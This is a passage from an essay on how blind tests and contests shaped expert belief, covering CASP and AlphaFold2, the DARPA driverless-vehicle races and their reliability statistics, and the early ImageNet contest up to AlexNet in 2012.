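| Scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s | Recalled in 2020; he says he never put it in the 2018 post | About two thirds of targets scored above 90 in 2020 |
| A median of about 80, on hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved | Recalled in 2020, soon afterwards | A median of 92.4 |

In 2020 he described his old forecast as a median of between 70 and 90 in 2022. That is looser than what he had written, and it leaves out the condition that the trend would continue, which he had doubted. The result came about two years earlier than the written forecast, and seven or more years earlier than the unwritten one, which is known only from memory.

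There is reason to trust that memory, because he turned down credit he could have accepted. When people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as proof that he had foreseen the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not". He also recalled that he might have thought such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. The organisers had recorded the same belief in 2008, when they created a category for refining rough models on the assumption that methods based on known structures would never reach atomic accuracy unaided. After CASP14 they wrote that this assumption seemed to be incorrect. Few changes of expert opinion in CASP's history are so well documented both before and after.

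His forecast was also fairly accurate for every group except DeepMind. He noted that the second-best group in 2020 did about as well as he had expected of the field. The best automatic programs of 2020, none of them DeepMind's, roughly matched the best results of 2018. An expert can therefore judge a field's rate of progress well without being able to predict how a single entrant will do.

### How quickly opinion moved

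Opinion changed quickly. At the December meeting, the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. About a week after the results came out, AlQuraishi wrote that he sensed most participants agreed. Lupas and colleagues also described a consensus a few months later.

AlQuraishi noticed that the specialists came closest to unanimity in accepting the result, although AlphaFold2 had made parts of their research obsolete. They had agreed years before on how to score predictions, and they knew how other groups had scored on the same proteins. Scientists in more distant fields had more mixed reactions, judging by Twitter. Some raised the possibility of overfitting, which the blind targets largely ruled out, and others said they would wait for errors as small as 0.2 Å. AlQuraishi replied that many uses in biology need accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å.

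The evidence for this contrast is thin, since it is one specialist's impression of social media. He also ran a Twitter poll of biologists, which he called "very unscientific". About 80% said the program's accuracy made them pretty or very excited, and about 10% were unimpressed.

The blind test let specialists accept that the predictions were accurate before they understood the method. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at the meeting gave almost no detail, whereas its 2018 talks had given enough for other groups to reproduce much of the work. If a company had announced the same figures in a press release with as little detail, researchers would have had good reason to wait before believing them.

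### The dispute over "solved"

People who disagreed about whether AlphaFold2 had solved the problem were often using different standards. The organisers' 2005 standard was a score above 90 for almost all models. In 2020, only about two thirds of all targets and about 30% of the hardest ones scored above 90, so by that standard the problem was not quite solved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that the hardest targets tended to have the poorest experimental data, so some of the shortfall may be due to the experiments. They nevertheless called the results "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins".

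AlQuraishi used the word differently. For him, a scientific problem is one that nobody knows how to solve, while an engineering problem may take enormous effort but experts know roughly what it requires. By his definitions, AlphaFold2 had turned the prediction of single structures from a scientific problem into an engineering one. He thought it could predict an ordinary protein chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given the sequences of related proteins. Unusual cases remained, such as proteins containing metals or artificial amino acids, but he argued that anyone who insisted on covering every such case would never be able to call the problem solved.

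In 2022 Peter Moore and colleagues disputed this in a letter in *Science* titled *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. Other critics objected that a solution should involve understanding, or should work from a single sequence, without using those of evolutionary relatives. Lupas and colleagues dismissed these objections as semantics.

The objection about relatives implied that the program would do worse where evolutionary information was missing. Antibodies are the clearest case. The body develops them to fit a particular target, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history in which mutations in one matched mutations in the other. Predicting how the two fit together was still a major weakness in 2024, and the organisers think this is probably because the evolutionary information is missing. The objection has less support for single chains, since AlphaFold2 did well in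 2020 even on proteins with few known relatives.

Some of the confusion arises because "protein folding" can mean either the final shape of a protein or the process by which a chain reaches that shape. CASP compares only shapes, so no score in it could show that anyone can predict the process. AlQuraishi called predicting the process a completely different problem, one that might take five years or a hundred to solve. Anyone who concluded from the headlines that scientists now understood how proteins fold had changed their mind about something the contest didn't test.

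### The rounds of 2022 and 2024

AlQuraishi made another forecast in 2020 that later rounds could test. He wrote that predicting how several proteins fit together would be easier than predicting single proteins had been before AlphaFold2, though a shortage of known complexes might hinder it. He was less sure about proteins that switch between several shapes.

He was largely right about complexes. Predictions of them became enormously more accurate in 2022, because groups applied AlphaFold's methods to them. For single proteins, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group, and most of the top ones used AlphaFold2 in some form. The assessors also judged all single chains together for the first time, because the distinction between those with and without a template, which had organised the contest for decades, no longer mattered much. Groups had adopted AlphaFold2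 within a single round, as they had contact prediction, but using the program did not mean accepting the larger claims made for it.

The 2024 round, CASP16, was disappointing. The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, wrote in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that things "seem to have stalled". But the scores were flat for different reasons in different categories.

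Scores for single proteins were flat because there was almost no room left to improve. The median had been above 90 since 2020, and the organisers think agreement with experiment is now about as close as the experiments allow. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* called the progress since 2022 "very subtle". Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, agreed that the problem was largely solved, but listed irregular regions and the effects of mutations as still difficult. GDT_TS measures the chain's backbone, so scores can be near the maximum while a biologist still can't learn what a particular mutation does.

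In other categories the scores were flat because the methods did not work well. RNA is a molecule related to DNA that can also fold into complicated shapes. There were 42 RNA targets in 2024, and almost every prediction made without a template was poor. Deep learning did no better on them than older methods. Of ten targets that each had several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and for only one of those were there accurate predictions of shapes that nobody had seen before. Results for complexes were somewhere in between, and their scores rose a little, but perhaps only because the targets were easier.

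Whether AlphaFold3, DeepMind's newer program, did well at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins depends on how much error is acceptable. The organisers ran it as a control, and it beat every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Computational researchers usually count anything below 2.5 Å as a success, which would make this an excellent result. But the organisers thought a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want about 1 Å, and by that standard AlphaFold3 failed about half the time.

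### Choosing targets that programs fail on

The organisers responded by changing what the contest tests. CASP (2026) lists immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and difficult proteins and complexes among the categories for the seventeenth round, CASP17. Ordinary single proteins are no longer a focus. As a rule of thumb, CASP's call for targets asked experimenters for structures that AlphaFold3 models poorly and said that those it can model well are probably not worth sending.

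This is a sensible way to find out what programs still cannot do, but it makes the scores a poor record of progress. Suppose laboratories offer 100 new structures, and a program scores 92 on 80 of them and 50 on the other 20, for an average of 83.6. If the next round uses only proteins like those 20, the same program will average 50. A much better program that averages 70 on them will still score lower than the first program did in the earlier round.

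The rule can also distort the ranking within a round. Suppose programs A and B each fail on 20 proteins out of 100, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the 20 on which A fails, A gets none right and B gets about 16, although the two are equally good. Most entrants build on AlphaFold and share many of its weaknesses, so the effect will be smaller for them. It will be largest for a program with an unrelated design, which may look like a breakthrough even if it is no more accurate overall.

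CASP says it will also score results by the previous round's criteria where possible. This corrects for changes in the scoring but not in the proteins. Running an unchanged older program on each new set of targets is a better control, and the organisers did this in 2024 with AlphaFold3 and a server running AlphaFold2. However, if AlphaFold3 helped to select the targets, its low score is partly an effect of the selection. Including a small random sample of new structures, regardless of how well programs predict them, would avoid this.

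The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. CASP had promised to post the assessors' results on its website a day earlier. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their answers. The centre itself supplied the news, and the report gives rankings but no scores. Rankings only compare teams with each other, so they can't show whether the plateau has ended.

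Companies are again announcing results from their own tests. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of DeepMind, found large improvements over AlphaFold3 on several tasks, including antibodies. The improvements may well be real, but the company chose the tests and published the results itself, much as researchers did before CASP began.

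### Whether CASP caused the breakthrough

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that researchers would have pursued some of their enthusiasms for years if the contest had not shown "very clearly" that they were duds. This fits the record of the first round, though Moult is not a neutral judge of his own contest.

CASP probably also helped attract DeepMind. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Moult says the company chose protein structure because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, also said he preferred problems with clear objectives and measures. If CASP did help attract DeepMind, it influenced who worked on the problem as well as how others judged the result.

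A contest alone was clearly not enough, though. CASP ran for 24 years before DeepMind entered, and for much of that time the scores hardly changed. AlphaFold2 also needed the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of structures found by experiment, which took decades to build and, by Lupas and colleagues' estimate, cost many billions of dollars of public money. It also needed attention, a technique computer scientists had developed for processing language, and large databases of sequences.

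It is harder to judge how much DeepMind's resources mattered. AlQuraishi says training used about 128 of Google's specialised processors for several weeks, which is a lot for a university but not surprising for such a problem. He gives more weight to DeepMind's people and to its organisation, where experienced researchers worked full time on a shared goal. Universities mostly reward individual work, and their students leave after a few years.

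RNA offers a rough way to separate these causes. RNA structure prediction has had its own blind tests, called RNA-Puzzles, for years, and a CASP category since 2022. Researchers have applied deep learning to it, and AlphaFold3 can predict RNA structures. But far fewer structures are known for RNA than for proteins. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024. Even with blind tests and modern methods, the results are still poor. The organisers think scarce data is the more likely reason, although RNA may also be harder to predict.

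A test of general-purpose AI agents supports the same conclusion, though only indirectly. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that agents that could write their own code predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. The support is indirect because the result concerns data available during prediction rather than data used in training.

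The data probably made the breakthrough possible, and CASP probably brought it forward somewhat. Without any contest, DeepMind could have tested itself on recently published structures and might have reached the same accuracy. Other researchers would then have had to check that none of the answers were in the training data. The claim that CASP led experts to accept the result sooner is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it contributed to the method.

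### When an entrant pays for the contest

CASP costs little compared with the research it evaluates. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, lists $638,990 for 2024 and a project period ending on 31 May 2025. The US funding lapsed that year, and Google DeepMind, which had won two rounds of the contest, helped fund it with a gift.

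CASP and Google DeepMind were already close. CASP's published programme for its 2024 meeting lists John Jumper, one of AlphaFold2's creators, as the first keynote speaker. Its page for the 2026 round lists him on the scientific advisory board with Google DeepMind as his affiliation, although Scientific American reports that he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. David Baker, whose group came second to AlphaFold2 in 2020, is also on the board. CASP has always relied on advice from the people it tests, and having rivals on the board is safer than having only one of them.

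Blind targets, independent assessors and published predictions would make it hard for a donor to change the scores. A donor could more easily influence the choice of categories or how the organisers interpret a result, and that would be much harder to detect. The 2026 categories show no sign of favouritism, since they concentrate on AlphaFold3's failures, but they do make one company's program the standard for deciding which proteins are worth testing.

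Depending on a single funder may be a bigger danger to CASP than bias. A company can lose interest in a contest once it has won, and by August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Having several funders with competing interests would reduce both risks, and the amount is small enough for them to share easily.

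## Driverless vehicle races: the DARPA Grand Challenges

The DARPA Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles produced much less data than CASP, where each program predicts dozens of protein structures per round and assessors score every prediction from 0 to 100. Each Grand Challenge finalist drove the course once, in public, and either finished in time or didn't. In this kind of test, which engineers call a field trial, the whole machine has to work outdoors, so a loose part can end a run just as bad software can.

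The result of a field trial is persuasive because anyone can understand it. But with about 20 entrants and one run each, it is hard to tell a good vehicle from a lucky one. And if a vehicle stops at mile 7, nobody learns how it would have handled mile 8.

### Expectations before the first race

Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but research gave little reason to expect this. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that by 2002 more than a decade of military funding had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes". DARPA then offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross the Mojave Desert by itself in under ten hours.

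The organisers do not seem to have counted on a winner. DARPA's rules of February 2003 said that if nobody won in 2004, it would repeat the race about once a year until somebody did or its authority to award the prize ran out. This is weak evidence, because a careful organiser would include such a clause anyway. Shortly before the race, American Scientist's *Racing Without Drivers* reported only that the organisers hoped for some useful innovations. DARPA clearly underestimated how many people would want to try. Its report to Congress on the second race (DARPA 2006) quotes a December 2004 magazine article saying that DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen teams. More than 100 applied.

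The best-known doubt from that time came from the labour economists Levy and Murnane (2004), who asked in *The New Division of Labor* which tasks people would keep as computers improved. One of their examples was turning left across oncoming traffic, which requires a driver to judge the size, position and danger of everything in view. About ten years later, the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quoted the passage and concluded that Google's self-driving car had refuted it.

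That is unfair to the economists, who wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was enormously difficult "at present" and made an exception for highly structured situations. They also wrote in their first chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists make progress. The passage described 2004 correctly, but it is poor evidence of what roboticists believed, because neither economist was a roboticist.

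### Qualifying and the secret route

DARPA chose its finalists more carefully for the second race, in October 2005. It received 195 applications, watched 136 videos and sent staff to see 118 vehicles drive a short test course. It then invited 43 teams to a week of trials at a California speedway, where the vehicles had to pass through a narrow gate, climb a steep hill and drive through a tunnel that blocked satellite navigation. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, and DARPA chose 23 for the desert race. The event cost about $7.8 million, plus a $2 million prize.

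These trials strengthen the evidence from the final. Each team had at least three attempts, and DARPA found that the vehicles that did well at the speedway also did well in the desert. That would be unlikely if finishing had been mostly luck.

DARPA closed the area around the route to teams in late July and gave them the course only two hours before the start. They could practise in other deserts but could not prepare for this route, which made the race something like a blind test. The course file was detailed, though. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo et al., 2006) describes 2,935 points marking a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with a speed limit for each stretch. A vehicle only had to find the drivable ground inside the corridor and avoid obstacles, not choose a route.

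People could also do some of the work before the start. Carnegie Mellon University's team had about twenty people waiting for the file, 13 of them route editors. They adjusted the planned path using aerial photographs and records from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving, and marked places where the vehicles should slow down. The vehicles then drove without help, but they followed a plan that people had checked in detail.

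### The failure of 2004

Fifteen vehicles reached the starting area on 13 March 2004. Two teams withdrew just before the start, according to Scientific American, and Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) also counted 13 vehicles setting off. The course was 142 miles long. *DARPA Grand Challenge* (Fulton and Pransky, 2004) reports that Carnegie Mellon's Hummer went farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, and one went into reverse after meeting sagebrush. The pickup truck that came third stopped with a football-sized rock under its front wheel because its software did not make it accelerate over the rock.

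Observers disagreed about whether the event had succeeded. The Register's *DARPA figures out how to run a $2m robot race* (2004) called it a flop. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, called it a great success, and Fulton and Pransky reported that people viewed it as a technological breakthrough. Nobody disputed how far the vehicles had travelled, but Tether judged the event by how many people it had drawn to the problem, while The Register judged it as a race.

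The result should not have made experts much more pessimistic about how soon driverless vehicles would work. Every vehicle would have failed if the technology had been twenty years away, and probably also if it had been two years away, because one serious mistake every few miles is enough to keep a vehicle from finishing a 142-mile course.

Sebastian Thrun, who had recently become head of Stanford University's AI laboratory, had never considered building a self-driving car before the 2004 race. The magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley* calls the result "a humiliation for the entire field of robotics" and says it inspired him to try. He formed a team that July.

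### The success of 2005

Ten days before the second race, Tether said DARPA wanted to "take the technical excuse off the table". He was stating DARPA's purpose, not forecasting the result, and he gave no odds that any vehicle would finish.

Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, took just under seven hours, about 11 minutes faster than the next vehicle. Two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon and one from a Louisiana team also finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a 15-ton truck called TerraMax, took nearly 13 hours of driving and stopped overnight in the desert with its engine running.

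| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles that set off | 13 | 23 |
| Length of course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Longest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Finished | 0 | 5, four of them within the time limit |

By DARPA's count, 22 of the 23 finalists beat the best distance of 2004, though its results list one of the 22 at 7 miles, a rounded figure. Most of the field had improved a lot but still stopped far short of the finish, with the median finalist covering 26 miles, about a fifth of the course.

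The trade magazine Vision Systems Design reported within a week that the race had "proved" that vehicles could drive themselves over long distances and difficult ground at the speeds the military needed. DARPA's report made nearly the same claim, which was fair for a prepared route in an empty desert. The winners, Thrun and colleagues, were more careful. They wrote that nothing on the course had moved (officials stopped the slower vehicle when a faster one caught it) and that Stanley could not drive in traffic. Stanley also could not tell tall grass from rocks.

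DARPA also told Congress that the race had "changed perspectives" on what driverless vehicles could do. As evidence, it cited heavy press coverage, research proposals from people new to the agency, and students who mentioned the race when applying to graduate school. These show interest in the problem rather than a change in what experts thought possible. DARPA had listed changing perceptions among its goals, so it was reporting on its own success.

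### What eighteen months of engineering changed

The 2005 route differed from the 2004 route, so some of the improvement could have come from an easier course. In 2004 the mountains came early, and no vehicle got past them to the flatter, straighter section. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed, and its hardest section, a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side, came at the end. Stanley reached its top speed of 38 miles an hour before mile 6. Twenty-two vehicles beat the 2004 record of seven miles, but the first seven miles were flat in 2005 and mountainous in 2004, so this is much weaker evidence of better vehicles than it sounds.

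The course cannot explain why five vehicles finished, because all five also drove the steep pass. Carnegie Mellon entered the same Hummer, Sandstorm, in both races, and it covered 7.4 miles in the first and the full 132 in the second. The team had changed its equipment and software between the races, which is the change one would want to measure.

Stanford's own records are even stronger evidence. The team measured the average distance between failures that required a person to take over. It was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials had no such failures. The team ran these tests itself, on several different courses, and the 418 miles are counted from the last failure. But an improvement of several hundredfold is far too large to be explained by these limitations.

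A larger field helped too, because having more teams raises the best result even if the average team is no better. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new, including Stanford's.

The race was good evidence that several approaches worked, but luck affected who won, so it was poor evidence about which was best. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, which filled its map with obstacles that weren't there and made it swerve sharply four times. The ground beside the road happened to be drivable. On the steep pass, the team believed that driving 66 centimetres further to the left would have been fatal in many places. The team also estimated that without its camera system Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes to finish and might have lost to Sandstorm.

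### Traffic in 2007

In a 2006 report, DARPA named city driving as an unsolved problem. Its next race, the Urban Challenge, addressed that problem in November 2007 on a disused air force base in California. Vehicles drove about 60 miles on paved roads and through four-way intersections, alongside one another and cars with human drivers. They had to obey California's traffic laws, and judges deducted points for violations.

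Eleven vehicles qualified for the final and six finished, according to DARPA (2014). Carnegie Mellon's Boss came first and won $2 million, Stanford's Junior came second, and Virginia Tech's car came third. MIT's vehicle collided with Cornell's but still placed fourth. Officials disqualified TerraMax after it nearly drove into a building.

This race came much closer than the desert races to the task Levy and Murnane had described. Less than four years after their book came out, several computers could handle intersections with other cars around. But the organisers had staged the traffic, and there were no pedestrians. Three of the 11 vehicles also hit something, or nearly did, within a few hours, which would be a very bad record in ordinary city driving.

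The entrants' choice of equipment indicates what they had come to believe. Seven of the 11 finalists carried a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that David Hall had built for his two-man team in 2005, although his own vehicle covered only 26 miles that year. None used the stabilised laser mount that Carnegie Mellon had developed for its second- and third-placed vehicles. Stanford itself reused little of its winning software. The teams had evidently studied why vehicles succeeded or failed, rather than simply copying those that placed highest.

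Tether said there would be no further driving race, though DARPA later held prize contests in other fields, including one for disaster robots in 2015 and one for software that repairs security flaws. Another race on a similar course in 2009 or 2011 might have shown how quickly the vehicles were becoming safer. Instead, development moved into companies, where outsiders could see much less of the progress.

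### From the races to robotaxis

Google started its self-driving car project under Thrun in 2009, and the project later became the company Waymo. Mike Montemerlo, who had led Stanley's software team, works there. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Hall's company, Velodyne, sold his sensor for about $75,000 and that the sensor became the industry standard.

Google's founders gave the team tests much like DARPA's. The cars first had to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. They then had to complete ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, which took another year and a half. An attempt failed if the person behind the wheel touched the brakes. The team could repeat a route until a car succeeded, so the route tests showed that the cars could complete each route, but not how often they would.

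Several companies then promised driverless cars by about 2020. Nissan said in August 2013 that it would have commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020. Ford said in August 2016 that it would build a fully driverless vehicle for ride services in large numbers by 2021. Neither company met its date. Companies raising money or competing for engineers have reason to sound confident. Wladawsky-Berger (2016) describes a meeting that reached considerable consensus on most topics but split on driverless cars. Some participants expected fully autonomous vehicles to be everywhere within a decade or so, while others, including him, doubted it.

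The forecasts that proved wrong came six to nine years after the last race, when Google had already been testing on public roads for years, so the races alone do not explain the missed dates. The races had made it reasonable to believe that driverless cars were possible, but they provided almost no information about how long it would take to make such cars safe enough to sell.

Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win and nearly 13 after the Urban Challenge. Growth was slow at first and then fast. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,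 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

The optimists at the 2016 meeting were therefore about right on timing for people who live in central San Francisco, but wrong for most of the country. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates by city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, a tiny fleet compared with overall American traffic. The business is not yet clearly profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though it also contains other companies.

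The military, for which DARPA organised the races, moved more slowly. In 2014, a year before Congress's deadline, DARPA gave two examples of progress, a version of TerraMax that its maker had developed for the Marine Corps and another vehicle still in development.

Participants now describe the 2005 race as the beginning of self-driving cars. Thrun told Smithsonian magazine, in *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*, that it was "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car" and that earlier efforts had led nowhere. Earlier, in 2006, he and his colleagues had written that several systems from the 1990s showed "impressive results" in traffic. DARPA conceded in 2014 that the effects of the races were not easy to quantify, but on its *Grand Challenge* web page it credits them with helping to make driverless fleets "a near certainty". In both cases, the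 more careful account is more believable.

### How little one successful run says about safety

Suppose a vehicle has a serious failure once every *m* miles on average, and that a failure is equally likely on every mile. Its chance of driving *d* miles without one is

e^(−d/m)

where e is about 2.718. For the 132 miles of the 2005 course, this gives:

| Average distance between failures | Failures per million miles | Chance of a clean 132-mile run |
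|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 44 miles | 22,700 | 5% |
| 132 miles | 7,600 | 37% |
| 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 88% |
| 50,000 miles | 20 | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 miles | 1 | 99.99% |

At 95% confidence, a single clean run rules out only failure rates above one every 44 miles, or about 22,700 per million miles. The run is almost useless for telling the better vehicles apart. A vehicle that fails once in a million miles is only 1.14 times as likely to finish as one that fails once in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, an expert who thought a vehicle was equally likely to be either kind before the race should, after a clean run, give a 53% probability that it is the safer kind.

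Testers would need about 3 million miles without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a vehicle fails less than once in a million miles. That is roughly 22,700 consecutive runs of the desert course, which would take one car about 18 years of driving day and night at Stanley's average speed.

The 2005 result looks less impressive when the whole field is counted. The 23 finalists drove about 1,110 miles in total and 18 of them failed to finish, or one failure every 62 miles. The finishers did better than that average, but the average is a reasonable picture of the technology that people were calling proven.

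The table also helps explain why progress looked so sudden. In July 2005, Stanley was already about twenty times more reliable than in December, but it was still failing about every 20 miles and would have had roughly a 1 in 700 chance of finishing. By October, if it was failing once every 400 miles, its chance was about 72%. In a pass-or-fail race, most of a steady improvement stays hidden and then appears all at once, so an expert who sees only the races will tend to be too pessimistic before the first success and too optimistic after it.

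Google's cars later drove far enough for their failure rates to be meaningful. By about 2013 they had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, roughly twice as far as an average American drives between crashes, but a person had always been ready to take over. Thrun estimated that on its own the car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, and said of the risk, "You would never accept it." A car with that failure rate would still finish the desert course 99.7% of the time.

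By August 2026, Waymo had reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), about 1.5 million times the length of that course. It was adding about 50 million miles every quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Over such distances, even fairly rare crashes happen often enough to count. Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). The company made this comparison itself, but it draws on far more driving than any race.

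Even this many miles support a claim only about the conditions in which the cars drove them. In November 2026, California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation, because they drive so few of their miles in it.

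## A shared image test repeated every year: ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Each program named the objects in 100,000 photographs, so luck hardly affected its score, unlike in the desert races. But it was much less obvious than in those races what a good result proved. People often date the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to the contest's third round.

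### How the contest worked

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building the ImageNet dataset in 2007. Her team took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and used search engines to find candidate photographs for them. The team then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reports 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 categories.

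The contest used 1,000 of those categories. From 2012, entrants received about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and another 50,000, called the validation set, to check their progress. They also received 100,000 test photographs without labels. Entrants sent their programs' guesses to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels. This was a held-out test set rather than a blind test. The test photographs stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so scores from those years are directly comparable, but entrants could also overfit to the photographs.

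Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things. The organisers therefore let a program make five guesses and counted it right if any of them matched the label:

top-5 error = photographs whose label is not among the five guesses ÷ all test photographs

Suppose a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple, and its label is "strawberry". A program makes five guesses and is right if one of them is strawberry. If it guesses apple, lemon, orange, bowl and banana, it is wrong, even though the picture contains an apple. Guessing at random gives an error rate of 99.5%, which is what one entry scored in 2014.

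The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and giving partial credit for near misses such as the wrong breed of dog. All the measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error. This made the scores sound much more impressive. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), the consultant Andrew Howard reports that his program had a top-5 error of 14.2% on the validation set, but its first guess was wrong 34.7% of the time.

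### Opinion before 2012

In 2010 most image recognition programs relied on rules, written by researchers, for summarising small patches of a photograph by their edges, colours and textures. Each program combined these summaries, known as features, into a long list of numbers, and learned only the last step, matching lists to labels. A neural network learns its own features from the pixels. It consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them to reduce errors.

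About five years after the 2012 contest, Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that mainstream researchers in his field, including him, had not thought neural networks could match hand-designed features. He recalled telling Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used. This account relies on Malik's memory, and he liked to think the conversation had helped inspire Hinton's entry, but his admission that he had been wrong is some reason to believe him.

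The early rounds support him. Eleven teams entered the main task in 2010 and four in 2011, and according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, none of them used a deep neural network. People who expected networks to win would probably have entered one.

Some researchers doubted that the dataset was worth building. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". At the 2009 conference where her team presented ImageNet, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on the contest as a graduate student, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people wondered why collecting data would be intellectually interesting (*In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, 2025). Jia Deng, who led much of the work, has recalled sceptics asking why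 anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one well.

The first two rounds did little to answer them. The lowest error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and the number of teams fell by more than half. Li wrote in her memoir that it was time to start wondering "if we'd lost" the bet. By 2012 the contest had given experts some reason to doubt that more data would help, but it had tested only methods that turned out to make poor use of it. The flat protein scores of the same period were misleading for a similar reason.

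### The result of 2012

The winning team in 2012, SuperVision, was Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes their program, which others later named AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, a design that checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. Yann LeCun had used such networks to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, and by one account they at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States.

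AlexNet was similar in design to a network that LeCun described in 1998, but about a thousand times larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 60,000. The team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors, chips that Nvidia had designed for video games.

AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had an error of 16.4% when trained only on the photographs available to every team, according to the official results from ImageNet (2012). The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, so the fair gap is 9.8 percentage points. The gap is usually given as 10.9 points, based on a 15.3% AlexNet entry that used extra training photographs from outside the contest.

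Chance cannot explain either gap. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that a different random sample of test photographs would probably have changed each score by no more than about half a point. Of the five teams that finished behind SuperVision, four scored between 26.2% and 29.6% and the fifth scored 34.5%, so the best hand-designed methods seem to have been near a limit.

### The argument in Florence

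The teams presented their work on an October afternoon in Florence, at a workshop attached to a European computer vision conference. ImageNet's programme shows that SuperVision spoke last, for 25 minutes, before half an hour of discussion.

Two fairly detailed accounts of that discussion differ in emphasis. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Understanding AI quotes, LeCun stood up after the talk, called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision" and added, "This is proof." Malik, who was also there, remembered that everyone was impressed but that people argued about how general the result was. They asked whether it would extend beyond labelling whole photographs to tasks such as finding each object in a scene, and whether other groups could reproduce it. Some also worried about the training method, which improves a network in small steps and might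 in theory get stuck at a poor solution.

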